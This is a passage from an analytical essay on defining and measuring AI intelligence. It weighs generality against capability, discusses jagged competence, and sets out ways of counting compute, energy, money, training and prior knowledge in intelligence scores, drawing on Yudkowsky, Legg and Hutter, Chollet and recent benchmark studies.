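A definition that ranks systems on a single scale has to trade breadth against strength. Yudkowsky requires intelligence to be cross-domain but gives no formula for breadth. *Seq Rerun Efficient Cross-Domain Optimization*, a forum page that introduces his 2008 post on the subject, summarizes it in one sentence that covers resources and prior optimization but not domains. If we add up bits, a specialist with 100 bits in one domain scores higher than a generalist with 10 bits in each of nine. Yudkowsky would presumably still favour the generalist, but he doesn't say how many bits an extra domain is worth.

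Legg and Hutter's measure is a weighted sum of an agent's performance across environments, so the weights determine how breadth trades off against strength. A specialist that gets all the reward in one environment and none elsewhere outscores a generalist that gets a tenth of the reward everywhere only if that one environment has more than a tenth of the total weight. Chess has that much weight on Hibbard's machine.

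Chollet ties intelligence to a *scope*, a set of tasks that the tester chooses and values. He regards even human intelligence as general only within a limited range of tasks. A specialist can outscore a generalist if the scope is narrow or the tester puts most of the value on its speciality. But it must also learn that speciality quickly, because Chollet's score measures how well a system acquires skill, not how much it already has. Deep Blue would score badly even if the scope contained only chess, since its programmers supplied most of what it needed.

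With separate scores for capability and generality, nobody has to fix the rate in advance. A patchy system that solves half the tasks at every level up to 20 has a capability of 10, twice that of the thorough system, but a much lower generality. Which system is better depends on the job, because a research group looking for a proof can discard the failures and a hospital can't.

### Generality instead of intelligence

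Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, propose that evaluators measure generality instead of intelligence. They identify three assumptions behind intelligence testing: that a system should do well on many tasks (generality), that a fixed set of tasks can represent what matters (stability), and that intelligence is a real property that explains success (realism). They want to keep only generality, arguing that intelligence has no agreed definition and that supposed tests of it predict little. For example, language models rank differently on the ARC-AGI puzzles than on LMArena, which measures human preferences.

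To show that generality doesn't depend on the other assumptions, they imagine three engineers who build robots to play handball, badminton and polo. One trains a robot for all three sports and succeeds. Another trains a robot only for handball and badminton, and it fails at polo. The third looks for a common "athletic intelligence" and finds that no single set of abilities suits all three games. But the example assumes this last failure without demonstrating it, and the realists and their critics disagree about exactly this question of whether different tasks draw on a common ability.

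The proposal's measure of generality is also flawed. Dhar and colleagues first define generality as average performance, which makes the thorough and patchy systems equal. They then point out, correctly, that an average can't distinguish a system that fails on trivial tasks from one that fails only on the hardest, and switch to 1 divided by the spread. However, their formula for spread differs from the 2021 one they cite. It measures how far the difficulty of the tasks a system solves varies from its average, so it penalises success over a wide range of difficulty. A perfect system, which solves all 100 tasks, has a spread of 9.1, against 6.5 for the patchy system, so it counts as less general. A system that solves only the ten hardest tasks has a spread of 0.3 and counts as more general than either. The 2021 formula gives the perfect system a spread of zero, as it should.

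Even with a corrected formula, generality couldn't replace intelligence. A system that solves only the ten easiest tasks also has a spread of zero, so evaluators still need a measure of strength.

Realists have a good argument that scores on a few tasks help predict scores on others, which is useful because a tester can try only a few. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed the scores of 156 language models on ten widely used benchmarks and found that one factor accounts for 75% of the variance, with every benchmark strongly related to it. A model's results on some of these benchmarks are therefore a good guide to its results on the others, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that such scores predict little.

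Dhar and colleagues anticipate part of this reply, saying that overlapping demands between tasks could produce the correlations without a single underlying capacity. In a study of 29 models reviewed in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, the factor that explained the most variance correlated at 0.70 with the logarithm of model size. Larger models may simply be better at most things, which counts against treating the factor as a discovery about minds. A tester can still use the factor for prediction without deciding what it is, though it is less useful for predicting which particular tasks a given model will fail.

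### How uneven current models are

AI researchers call this unevenness *jagged* intelligence, a term usually credited to Andrej Karpathy. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) describes performance that is highly competent in some areas and highly error-prone in others, where a small change in phrasing or formatting can turn success into failure. It cites a 2023 field experiment in which AI substantially improved management consultants' work on some realistic tasks but made it worse on others that appeared similar. Users see low generality as this kind of inconsistency, although tasks that seem equally hard to a consultant may not be equally hard for a model.

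*GENSTRAT* (2026) measures unevenness across strategic games. The method subtracts each model's average strength, predicts the remaining differences from five features of the games, and uses the prediction errors to calculate *local jaggedness*. The researchers split the data for nine models into random halves. Llama 3.3 70B was the most jagged in both halves, with scores of 0.34 and 0.36, and Qwen 3.5 came second with 0.18 and 0.16. DeepSeek V3.1 varied little from game to game. So models differ in how uneven they are, and strength alone doesn't explain the difference. But the rankings from the two halves correlated at only 0.57, so the order of most models is uncertain.

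*Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (2026) looks for a cause of uneven competence in a task simple enough to understand completely. One part computes five sums from a board of records. The other uses one of those sums and a setting carried over from earlier boards to determine the probabilities for the next board. The researchers trained networks only on the second part, then tested how much of the first part they had learned. The networks had learned the sums unevenly, which explained some of their failures on the second part. These networks are much simpler than a large language model, but the same thing could plausibly happen in one, since training on final answers can leave gaps in the intermediate skills those answers depend on.

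## Deciding whether and how resources enter the score

Two systems with the same capability and generality can use very different amounts of resources. One may run on a phone while the other fills a data centre. Kurzweil and Yudkowsky think this difference affects how intelligent they are, and Legg and Hutter think it doesn't.

### Superfluous or wrong

Legg and Hutter call a resource limit in the definition of intelligence "either superfluous, or wrong". If limited computation is an unavoidable part of reality, as it seems to be, every real system already faces the limit and the definition needn't mention it. If the limit is avoidable, somebody may one day discover a vastly more powerful way to compute, and it would be odd to deny that the resulting machines were intelligent. Legg and Hutter make a similar objection to a test by W. D. Smith, which includes only problems in the class P (roughly,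 those a computer can solve in a practical amount of time). If a breakthrough let machines solve some harder problems too, those machines would surely be more intelligent.

Their other argument concerns a rat with human abilities. A rat's brain weighs about 2 grams and a person's about 1,400, so dividing by brain mass would make this rat 700 times as intelligent as a person who can do the same things. That is a good argument against dividing, but one could still say that the rat's brain is far better designed. Legg and Hutter leave room for this, since they describe finding the algorithms with the greatest "efficiency of intelligence", meaning the most intelligence per unit of computation, as a key goal of AI research.

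Wang goes furthest in the other direction, defining intelligence as the ability of "an information processing agent to adapt to its environment with insufficient knowledge and resources". Kurzweil's definition measures how well a system uses what it has, whereas Wang's makes scarcity a condition for intelligence. A system that already knew every answer, or had time to try everything, would not need to adapt in this sense. AIXI has unlimited computation, so it seems to fall outside Wang's definition. Legg and Hutter suggest that Kurzweil's definition may be merely superfluous, but they don't say this of Wang's.

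Yudkowsky counts resources so that natural selection doesn't look as intelligent as human engineers. *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* argues that human engineers, given 3.85 billion years and 10<sup>44</sup> experiments, would make products overwhelmingly superior to biology's.

Legg and Hutter's environments don't limit how long an agent can think before acting, so the charge that a resource limit is superfluous is unconvincing. Limits can also change which behaviour is best. *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (Russell and Subramanian, 1995) gives an example from the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other, although both do better if neither does. When players with unlimited reasoning play a fixed number of rounds, constant betrayal is the only equilibrium. But if each player is a machine with a limited number of internal states, an essentially cooperative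 equilibrium also exists. The ideal behaviour for unlimited agents can therefore be a poor standard for judging limited ones.

The charge of being wrong holds against Wang's definition and against dividing by resources, but not against comparing two systems that have the same resources, as Yudkowsky does when he imagines giving the engineers evolution's budget.

### Forty bits and eighty bits

Yudkowsky's formula divided optimization by resources, but he answered Hanson's objection with an example that shows why this fails. One mind gets 40 bits of optimization from a trillion operations, and another gets 80 bits from two trillion. The ratios are equal, but Yudkowsky says the minds may not be equally well designed and the 80-bit mind is probably the better one.

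We can check this guess against blind search, which makes random tries and keeps the best result. The best of N tries usually falls in about the top 1/N of outcomes, so it scores about log<sub>2</sub> N bits. Suppose each try takes one operation. The table also includes a device that sets one switch correctly in a single operation.

| System | Operations | Bits | Bits per operation | Blind search on the same budget | Lead over blind search |
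|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40-bit mind | 10<sup>12</sup> | 40 | 4 × 10<sup>−11</sup> | 39.9 bits | 0.1 bits |
| 80-bit mind | 2 × 10<sup>12</sup> | 80 | 4 × 10<sup>−11</sup> | 40.9 bits | 39.1 bits |
| Switch device | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 bits | 1 bit |

The 40-bit mind does no better than blind search. To match the 80-bit mind, blind search would need about 600 billion times that mind's budget. A real try would take more than one operation, but this doesn't change the comparison between the minds. At 1,000 operations per try, blind search would score about 10 bits less on either budget, so both minds' leads over it would grow by the same amount.

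The ratio also makes the switch device 25 billion times as intelligent as either mind. It favours systems that do very little, because bits are on a logarithmic scale while operations are counted linearly. Blind search, for example, gets 0.01 bits per operation if it stops after 1,000 tries but only 0.00002 if it continues to a million, a 500-fold drop with no change in method.

### Hanson's production function

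Hanson suggested using a *production function* instead of dividing. This is the economist's formula for how output depends on inputs. A bakery's production function gives the number of loaves for any combination of ovens, bakers and flour. It also gives the *marginal return*, such as how many more loaves one extra baker would add, which may be none if the ovens are full. For a mind, the output could be performance on a task, and the inputs could include computation and memory. Blind search has a simple production function in which every doubling of the tries adds one bit, so after a trillion tries, another million add only about a millionth of a bit.

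Yudkowsky asked whether dividing extra output by extra resources was less naive than dividing total output by total resources. The marginal ratio is less naive because marginal returns can change as the budget grows, and the production function shows how they change.

His other objections are stronger. Production functions suit interchangeable inputs and outputs, like loaves of bread, but a second copy of a file adds little value. It is hard to measure input or output when a writer draws on a thousand unique memories to produce a unique essay. Economists can compare unlike things by their market prices, but those prices depend on the intelligence of the people who set them, so a society with stupid hedge funds will value things badly. Prices also don't help judge the intelligence of a whole economy, since a more powerful system might value the same resources quite differently.

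An observer also can't easily work out the values of resources from a mind's behaviour. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro pointed out that a well-run AI would balance its resources so that moving a little computing power from one task to another never helped. But if a mind values one unit of memory as much as two units of processing power, an observer can't tell whether memory is worth twice as much or the mind uses its processor half as well as it could.

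Yudkowsky conceded that he might have to settle for a *partial ordering*, which ranks some pairs of systems but not others. One system ranks above another if it achieves more with the same resources. This puts engineers above natural selection, if he is right about what they would do with its resources. But it doesn't rank the 40-bit and 80-bit minds, because the mind that achieved more also used more resources. A reader pointed out that we don't know what either mind would do with the other's resources, and suggested also asking how well a mind can use additional resources.

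A tester who wants to count resources can divide the score by them, compare the system with blind search, fix a budget in advance, or report what the system achieves at every budget.

### When a ratio works

A ratio of achievement to resources suits achievements that add up and require about the same resources each time. A company with a million invoices to process can sensibly compare programs by invoices processed per dollar, because doubling the budget doubles the number processed.

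For efficiency to matter, the saved resources must also have another use. A reader of *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* argued that it never makes sense to care how efficiently an agent pursues its *ultimate* goal, because there is nothing else to save the resources for. A chess program whose only goal is to win gains nothing by finishing with nine minutes left on its clock.

Legg and Hutter's "efficiency of intelligence" is also a ratio. AIXI shows why they keep it separate from intelligence. It has the highest possible score, but its efficiency is zero because it uses infinite computation.

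Ben Goertzel put the division inside the sum over environments. His 2010 measure, *efficient pragmatic general intelligence*, can be written as

the sum, over environments and goals, of weight × value ÷ computation used

where the tester chooses the weights, and the measure averages over the amounts of computation the agent might use. Because each result has its own divisor, cheap successes can swamp expensive ones. Suppose a test has an easy task and a hard task with equal weights of 0.5. A small agent solves the easy one with 1 unit of computation and fails the hard one. A large agent solves both, using 2 units on the easy task and 1,000 on the hard one. The small agent scores 0.5 and the large one about 0.25. For the large agent to win, the hard task would need more than 500 times the weight of the easy one.

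### Savings over blind search

The last column of the table avoids this bias towards tiny systems. Chis-Ciure and Levin (2025), in *Cognition All the Way Down 2.0*, propose a similar measure for living things:

search efficiency = log<sub>10</sub>(cost of a random walk ÷ cost to the organism)

A score of 3 means that the organism reaches its goal with a thousandth of the resources that random wandering would need. Chis-Ciure and Levin modelled amoeba-like cells that follow chemical signals and flatworms that regrow their heads after exposure to barium. Under assumptions they consider conservative, they found that these organisms were between two hundred and a sextillion (10^21) times as efficient as random wandering, which gives scores of about 2.3 to 21. If random tries replace the random walk, the 40-bit mind scores 0.04 on the same scale and the 80-bit mind scores 11.8.

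A score of 21 does not show that an organism is more intelligent than the 80-bit mind, because the size of the saving depends heavily on the space that the observer chooses. If the observer adds 999 useless options for every existing one, random search needs 1,000 times as many tries, while an organism that never considers the useless options uses no extra resources, so its score rises by 3. Toby's string of ten million identical bits is also a problem, because the trivial program that prints it saves nearly ten million bits of search. The measure also credits an organism with savings that may come from its evolutionary history.

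This method therefore works best for comparing systems that search the same space, when everyone agrees on what counts as a random try and how many resources it uses. For example, it would suit a comparison of two methods for searching the same list of chemical compounds.

### A fixed budget

Fixing the resources in advance avoids choosing an exchange rate between resources and results. Russell and Subramanian use this approach to define a standard for agents. A perfectly rational agent would always take the action with the best expected result, given what it knows, but working out that action takes time, so no such agent exists except in trivial environments. A program that eventually finds the right answer may also be useless, as in Russell and Subramanian's example of a chess program that always picks the right move but may take 10<sup>50</sup> times too long.

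They call an agent *bounded-optimal* if no other program that its hardware can run would do better in the same environment. The environment keeps changing while an agent thinks, and the agent takes no action in that time. They illustrate the idea with an automated mail sorter. Suppose a letter arrives every second, and the sorter can run either a program that reads 80% of addresses correctly in half a second or one that reads 99% correctly in three seconds. The faster program is better on this hardware because the slower one would miss most of the letters. On a computer four times as fast, the slower program needs only 0.75 seconds and becomes the better choice.

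The definition compares programs rather than individual decisions because a designer can choose a good program once, before the agent starts running. The agent could instead search for the best way to use its thinking time before each decision, but that search also takes time and is often harder than the decision itself.

Bounded optimality is a yes-or-no property, and for most interesting tasks nobody knows the best program. A tester can still give several systems the same budget and compare their results. This is the natural choice when the task has a real limit, such as a deadline or a research grant.

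In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) tested five AI models in this way on 68 conjectures posed or popularised by the mathematician Paul Erdős that were still open in August 2026. To solve one, a model had to prove or disprove it in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check proofs. Each model got one attempt per conjecture, limited to $300 and 72 hours. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two, at a cost of $218 and $247, and the other four models solved none. At this budget, the test can't rank those four, any of which might have been close to a proof or nowhere near one.

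Enforcing the budget was also difficult. OpenAI hadn't published Astra's prices, so Adamczewski and Bloom used those of GPT-5.6 Sol, which turned out to be about half as high. The unsuccessful attempts had actually cost $545 to $572 each. Astra had also disproved a third conjecture in this run, but that result didn't count because it actually cost $405. Even the corrected result isn't quite the same as a $300 test, because Astra's budget display showed only about $160 when it had spent $300, and Astra might have worked differently if the display had been accurate.

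### The whole curve

A ranking based on a single budget can be misleading, because a different budget may reverse it. Suppose one program solves 30 of 100 problems at $1 per problem and 35 at $1,000 per problem, while another solves 5 and 80. A graph of performance against cost shows both results, and is essentially Hanson's production function with one input. If one system's curve is higher at every budget, that system is better by Yudkowsky's partial ordering. If the curves cross, a tester can get a single ranking only by choosing one budget or deciding how much weight to give each. Those weights are as hard to justify as weights for environments.

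Adamczewski and Bloom made further attempts with Astra that give a rough idea of its curve. Astra solved five of the 68 conjectures across these attempts and the original run.

| Erdős problem | Attempts that succeeded | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

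A $100 limit would have excluded every success except two of the six disproofs of problem 74, which cost $47 and $84. A $300 limit would have kept all the successes on problems 74 and 126 but none on the other three problems. Astra also completed 172 attempts at 56 of the remaining conjectures and solved none, so the extra spending achieved very little. These results don't give a proper curve of solutions against spending, because the budgets and set-up varied, and Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) warns against treating the extra attempts as a benchmark score. Adamczewski and Bloom hope that others will measure this curve systematically.

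A model's ratio of cost to results depends on which costs are counted. Astra's benchmark run cost roughly $20,000, or $10,000 per solved conjecture. All the attempts together cost over $220,000, or at least $44,000 per solved conjecture. But the cheapest successful attempts at the five conjectures cost only $1,586 in total, so most of the money was spent on failures and on solving the same conjectures again. Reporting only the successes would make Astra seem far cheaper than it was.

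Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), a web page that tracks the benchmark, reports that 17 of the 68 conjectures had solutions by 29 October 2026. Many of the new solutions came from the more than 700 proofs OpenAI released that month. They show that more of the conjectures could be solved, but we can't add them to a performance-cost curve without knowing what OpenAI spent, including on failed attempts.

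## Counting compute, energy and money

OpenAI could report the resources used to produce its Erdős proofs in arithmetic operations, kilowatt-hours or dollars, and there is no fixed rate for converting between them. A tester who counts resources has to choose a unit and decide whether to start counting when the system receives a task or when its training starts.

### Operations and tokens

Yudkowsky compared the 40-bit and 80-bit minds by counting operations. Operations are a natural unit for comparing algorithms, because a given program does about the same amount of arithmetic on any chip. But the count leaves out the work of moving data between memory and processor, and the time the processor spends waiting for that data, so two programs with the same count can use very different amounts of time and electricity.

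Companies rarely publish operation counts for their models, so testers often count tokens instead, but a token from a large model takes more computation than one from a small model. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* compares two OpenAI models that each solved about 27% of FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens, and in December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. Token use fell almost ninefold but the cost fell only about threefold, so each GPT-5.2 token must have cost nearly three times as much.

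Even a single model's tokens differ in price. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) breaks down coding agents' token use and its cost at the list prices of the model Kimi K3. At a low reasoning setting, 90% of the tokens were cached input, which is text the model has already processed and stored, but these tokens accounted for only 27% of the cost. Output accounted for less than 4% of the tokens and 54% of the cost. An agent that keeps rereading its files therefore looks much more wasteful when its use is measured in tokens than in dollars.

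### Who pays for training

Most measures of efficiency count the resources a system uses when it runs but not those used to train it, which can change which system ranks highest. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) describes a program called CompressARC that does all its training while it runs, so these measures would count all of it. CompressARC attempts the ARC-AGI puzzles, in which the solver has to work out a rule from a few example grids. For each puzzle, it trains a new network on that puzzle alone, which takes about 20 minutes on one graphics card. It solves 20% of the evaluation puzzles in the first version of the test.

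A hypothetical rival system solves just as many puzzles in one minute each, but only after 100,000 minutes of training on the same card. The table gives the minutes per puzzle.

| Puzzles attempted in total | CompressARC | Rival, use only | Rival, training included |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 20 | 1 | 251 |
| 5,263 | 20 | 1 | 20 |
| 20,000 | 20 | 1 | 6 |

The rival is 20 times as efficient as CompressARC if the tester leaves out training, but CompressARC is more than 12 times as efficient if the tester spreads the rival's training over 400 puzzles. The rival becomes as efficient as CompressARC after about 5,263 puzzles, but nobody knows in advance how many puzzles a system will attempt before something better replaces it.

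Training is harder to count for a general model, because it also serves other tasks. If puzzles are 1% of the rival's work and the tester counts 1% of its training toward them, the rival needs only 3.5 minutes per puzzle over 400 puzzles and wins again. A buyer choosing between finished models can reasonably ignore training, since that money is already spent, but anyone deciding which system to build or which learning method is better has to include it.

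### Accuracy per watt and per joule

Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues (2025), in *Intelligence per Watt*, propose dividing a model's accuracy by the power it draws, and also give a version that uses energy:

accuracy per watt = average accuracy ÷ average power

accuracy per joule = average accuracy ÷ average energy per query

Power is the rate of using energy, and one watt is one joule per second. Suppose two computers each answer 70% of questions correctly. One draws 50 watts for 10 seconds per question, or 500 joules. The other draws 100 watts for 2 seconds, or 200 joules. The slow computer has twice the accuracy per watt, but the fast one has 2.5 times the accuracy per joule. On a laptop, the power draw affects whether the machine overheats, and the energy used per question determines how many questions it can answer on one battery charge.

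The study covered about a million queries, eight kinds of chip and more than 20 models small enough to run on a personal computer or workstation. Half the queries were real chat prompts, and nearly all the rest were reasoning problems. A chat answer counted as correct if a language model judged it at least as good as a much larger model's answer. Saad-Falcon and colleagues also paired the best small model of each year with one of the best local chips.

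| Year | Model | Chip | Correct answers | Accuracy per watt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Mixtral 8x7B | NVIDIA Quadro RTX 6000 | 23.2% | 0.0008 |
| 2024 | Llama 3.1 8B | NVIDIA RTX 6000 Ada | 48.7% | 0.0018 |
| 2025 | GPT-OSS-120B | Apple M4 Max | 71.3% | 0.0042 |

Accuracy per watt rose 5.3-fold in two years. Saad-Falcon and colleagues credit a factor of 3.1 to better models and 1.7 to better hardware. Accuracy per joule rose 18-fold, because newer chips also answer faster. They credit 3.1 of that to models and 5.9 to hardware. The factor for models equals the rise in correct answers, so the factor for hardware seems to include any energy that a newer model saves by itself.

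The energy figures cover only the chip that runs the model, leaving out the rest of the computer, cooling and all training. The researchers also ran one query at a time in these comparisons, which suits a personal computer but not a data centre. Processing 64 queries together on cloud chips raised accuracy per joule by a factor of 11 to 20. With single queries, the data-centre chips beat Apple's by a factor of at most 7.4, so processing queries together can matter more than the choice of chip.

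### Intelligence and the physics of information

Some researchers want a unit that doesn't depend on today's chips, and start from a physical limit. The physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit of information releases a minimum amount of heat, about 3 × 10<sup>−21</sup> joules at room temperature. Perrier (2025), in *Watts-Per-Intelligence*, uses this limit to find the least power that a given level of intelligence could require. The measure is power divided by intelligence, so lower is better, and a weighted sum of scores on a finite set of tasks stands in for universal intelligence. The argument has three steps:

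1. A task needs at least N irreversible operations, such as erasing a bit. Real hardware wastes energy, so the total is N times Landauer's minimum times an overhead factor F.
2. Intelligence is at most α times N, where α (alpha) is the most intelligence that one irreversible operation can yield.
3. Dividing power by intelligence cancels N. Watts per intelligence can't be lower than Landauer's minimum × F ÷ (α × the time taken).

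Designers can therefore improve the ratio by wasting less energy (a lower F) or by finding algorithms that get more out of each operation (a higher α). But the second step is an assumption, which Perrier motivates by arguing that planning involves merging and overwriting memories. Perrier acknowledges that it is unclear how widely the approach applies. Without a value for α, the formula can't be used to calculate the ratio for any real system. The physical minimum is also far below the energy used in practice, at only about 3 billionths of a joule for a trillion erasures.

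*Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (Takahashi and Hayashi, 2026) proposes separate measures for learning and control, both in bits per joule. The learning measure counts the new bits of structure about the environment that an agent stores. The control measure counts how many different results the agent's actions can reliably produce. For example, a robot arm that can move to any of eight positions has 3 bits of control. If a movement takes 6 joules, the arm scores 0.5 bits per joule.

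They also prove that the learning ratio has no upper limit if the tester leaves out the energy needed to blank the agent's memory. An agent that starts with every memory bit set to 0 can copy its environment perfectly by flipping each bit whose counterpart in the environment is 1. Repeating the flips would undo the copying, so the process erases nothing, and slow enough hardware could do it with almost no heat. The agent can learn a great deal with almost no energy because its memory was blanked beforehand. Counting the energy used for blanking restores Landauer's limit. A test that leaves out the resources used to train a model makes a similar omission.

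Takahashi and Hayashi want anyone who reports bits per joule to state which energy flows the figure includes, how much energy the system uses when idle, how long the episode lasts and how the memory is reset. They illustrate this with two small Pythia language models, which have 410 million and about a billion parameters. The larger one took an estimated 4.4 billion joules more to train, and its better predictions would save about 450 million bits in compressing a billion tokens of text. The extra training therefore yielded about 0.1 bits per joule. This figure depends on the number of tokens chosen, and with ten billion the same training would yield 1 bit per joule. This is another form of the problem of spreading a one-off use of resources over later tasks.

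*Toward a Physical Theory of Intelligence* (Fagan, 2026) divides goal-directed physical work by the amount of information a system irreversibly processes, instead of by joules. The work includes what a small action sets off, such as the work of a large machine started by a single switch. The result still depends on where the observer draws the system's boundary and on the scale of the description.

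In *Intelligence as Useful Structure*, Djordjevic (2026) objects that these energy measures don't distinguish useful structure from merely abundant structure. In his example, an agent sees two bits, one that determines which action is safe and one that is irrelevant. A rule learner stores only the relevant bit, a lookup table stores both, and a noise memoriser stores only the irrelevant one.

| Agent | Bits stored | Useful bits | Erasures during training | Stored bits per erasure | Useful bits per erasure |
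|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule learner | 1 | 1 | 16 | 0.063 | 0.063 |
| Lookup table | 2 | 1 | 24 | 0.083 | 0.042 |
| Noise memoriser | 1 | 0 | 16 | 0.063 | 0 |

The lookup table ranks first if all stored bits count, with the noise memoriser and the rule learner tied, but the rule learner ranks first if only useful bits count. Djordjevic chose the number of erasures, so the size of the rule learner's lead means little, but the objection to counting raw bits is sound. The objection is weaker against Takahashi and Hayashi's measure, which counts only bits about a variable that the test designer specifies. If the designer specifies only the relevant bit, their measure ranks the agents as Djordjevic's does. Both measures require someone to decide what is relevant, because physics doesn't determine what is relevant.

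Djordjevic's ratio also covers only learning, so a trained model that has stopped learning scores zero, however capable it is. He therefore reports capability separately. Accuracy per watt covers only the use of a trained model and leaves out learning.

### Cost per task

A single sum of money can include the costs of chips, electricity and staff. ARC Prize, which runs the ARC-AGI tests, plots each system's score against its cost per task. Its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* calls this relationship "a key measure of efficiency". The newest version of the test also counts a system's actions, which ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* treats as a measure of experience rather than of computation.

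Chollet and colleagues give these results for ARC-AGI-2 from late 2025:

| System | Score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| NVARC, the winner of the 2025 competition | 24% | $0.20 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 31% | $0.81 |
| Gemini 3 Pro with added software that refines its answers | 54% | $31 |

NVARC's score comes from a private set of puzzles, so the comparison with Gemini is approximate. The added software raised the score by 23 points and multiplied the cost by 38. Dividing score by cost would rank the system with this software last, although it solved the most puzzles.

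As with Astra's proofs, leaving out failures makes the cost per task look lower. *WorkFactory* (2026) averages each task's cost over completed attempts, excluding those that end in an execution error. If half of an agent's $2 attempts crash at the end, this method gives $2 per task, but a user pays an average of $4 for each completed attempt. *WorkFactory* uses prices from a single day. For a model with no exact price, it uses the price of another version or a common price for models of similar size.

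*Token Complexity Theory for AI-Augmented Computing* (2026) proves that prices can change which of two tasks is more expensive. Suppose a reading task takes 1,000 input tokens and 100 output tokens, while a writing task takes 200 and 300. If output tokens cost three times as much as input tokens, the reading task is more expensive (1,300 units against 1,100). If they cost five times as much, the writing task is more expensive (1,700 units against 1,500).

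### How fast are prices falling?

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, calculated the cost of running models on a benchmark by multiplying the number of tokens each model used by the token price at the time. They kept only models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and cost. Between April 2024 and November 2025, the price of a given score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. But the cost of running the best models rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, because these models were larger and reasoned for longer. OpenAI's o3 cost about $3,000 per ARC-AGI task at its highest setting.

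*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) finds a much slower decline. Its index combines scores from many benchmarks into one scale and tracks the price per token at a fixed level of capability. From January 2025 to July 2026, that price fell by about 40%, or a factor of 1.7, a year. Most of the decline came from new models that offered more capability at a similar price. Prices of existing models fell by only about 7% a year.

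The gap arises partly because Gundlach and colleagues track the best deals, while Zhu weights every listing equally. When Gundlach and colleagues included all models, the decline was nearly half as large. This can't explain the whole gap, because even the cheapest models above a fixed capability level in Zhu's data became only 37% to 57% cheaper a year. The two studies also cover different periods. Zhu's index fell during 2025 and then stayed roughly flat until July 2026, after Gundlach and colleagues' data end. Another possible reason is that a cheap model may reach a given score on one benchmark because its training data included similar questions, without being as capable elsewhere.

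Neither of Zhu's figures so far is per completed task. A model with cheap tokens can still be expensive if it uses many of them, and Gundlach and colleagues' method takes this into account. Zhu's August 2026 paper included a result per completed task, but the November revision withdrew it. The revised estimates range from a fall to a rise, and none is distinguishable from no change. Zhu had token counts from only one occasion, in July or August 2026, and applied them to every earlier month. The data also include only 14 of the 87 models that Luke Emberson and David Roodman used to estimate that the cost of a given performance had fallen about thirteenfold a year. Zhu's per-task estimates are therefore not evidence against a rapid fall.

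A falling price doesn't necessarily mean that models use resources more efficiently, since competition and cheaper chips also lower prices. To separate these causes, Gundlach and colleagues looked at models that anyone can download and run, which leave providers less room for profit, and adjusted for falling hardware prices. They attribute a factor of about 3 a year to better algorithms. This factor is more relevant for judging the models' efficiency than the overall factor of 5 to 10.

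### Choosing a unit

Operations are the best unit for comparing algorithms, because a faster chip shouldn't make an algorithm look better. Energy is better for comparing complete physical systems, such as a computer and a brain, which runs on about 20 watts. The two have no common unit of computation, and a brain has no market price. Energy also matters to anyone with a limited power supply. Buyers should use money, including the cost of failed attempts, because that is what they give up. But money is a poor denominator for intelligence itself, because halving a model's price would double its measured intelligence.

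## Counting experience and prior knowledge

Developers can also buy skill indirectly, by paying for training data or programmers' expertise. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) argues that with enough of either, developers can give a system any level of skill at a task without making it more intelligent. He therefore judges a system by how efficiently it acquires new skills, given what it knew at the start and how much practice it has had.

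### How to buy skill

Chollet's simplest example is a lookup table that stores situations together with good responses. Given a new situation, it returns the response stored with the most similar one. The table can barely generalize, and more data doesn't change that. But if its developers can generate unlimited examples, as they can for a video game, they can store so many situations that it plays well anyway. Programmers can also give a system skill by building in their own knowledge. Someone who solves an IQ question and writes the solution as a program has used intelligence, but Chollet considers the program no more intelligent than the ink and paper of a written proof.

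OpenAI trained OpenAI Five on 45,000 years of play of the video game Dota 2. It beat top human players at a restricted version of the game, with 16 characters instead of more than 100. But when OpenAI let the public play against it, people who weren't champions found reliable ways to beat it within days.

In people, skill is good evidence of intelligence. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong player must have learned it using abilities that could also be used for other things. We can't infer this about a machine that got its skill in another way. According to Chollet, skill at a task demonstrates intelligence only if the task is to learn a broad range of new skills.

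### Three ratios

Chollet's formal definition separates the learner from what it learns. A *task* presents situations, scores the responses and returns feedback, which may reveal the score. An *intelligent system* learns from the feedback and generates a *skill program*, which produces the responses. For example, the algorithm that trains a neural network to play a game is an intelligent system, and the trained network is a skill program.

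During training, the system writes a new skill program at every step, receives feedback on the program's response, and updates itself. The resulting sequence of situations, responses and feedback is the *curriculum*. The final skill program is then evaluated without further help from the system. Its average total score in the evaluation is its *skill*, and the tester decides what level counts as solving the task.

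The rest of the definition compares things with the shortest program that reaches this level, which we can call the solution. Chollet measures its length by Kolmogorov complexity. He also uses *relative* complexity, the number of bits needed to produce the solution from something already available, such as the system's initial code. He then defines three ratios:

- *Priors* are the share of the solution that the untrained system already supplies. If the solution is 100 bits long and producing it from the system's initial code takes 80 more bits, the priors are 0.2.
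- *Experience* is the relevant information that is new to the system at each step, added up over the curriculum and divided by the length of the solution. Noise doesn't count, and neither does repetition of something the system has already absorbed. If a slow learner fails to absorb a piece of information, the same information counts again the next time.
- *Generalization difficulty* is the share of the solution that is still missing when we have both the untrained system and the shortest program that performs as well as possible in training. (Chollet's text calls this the fraction "explained" by them, but his equation gives the fraction left over.)

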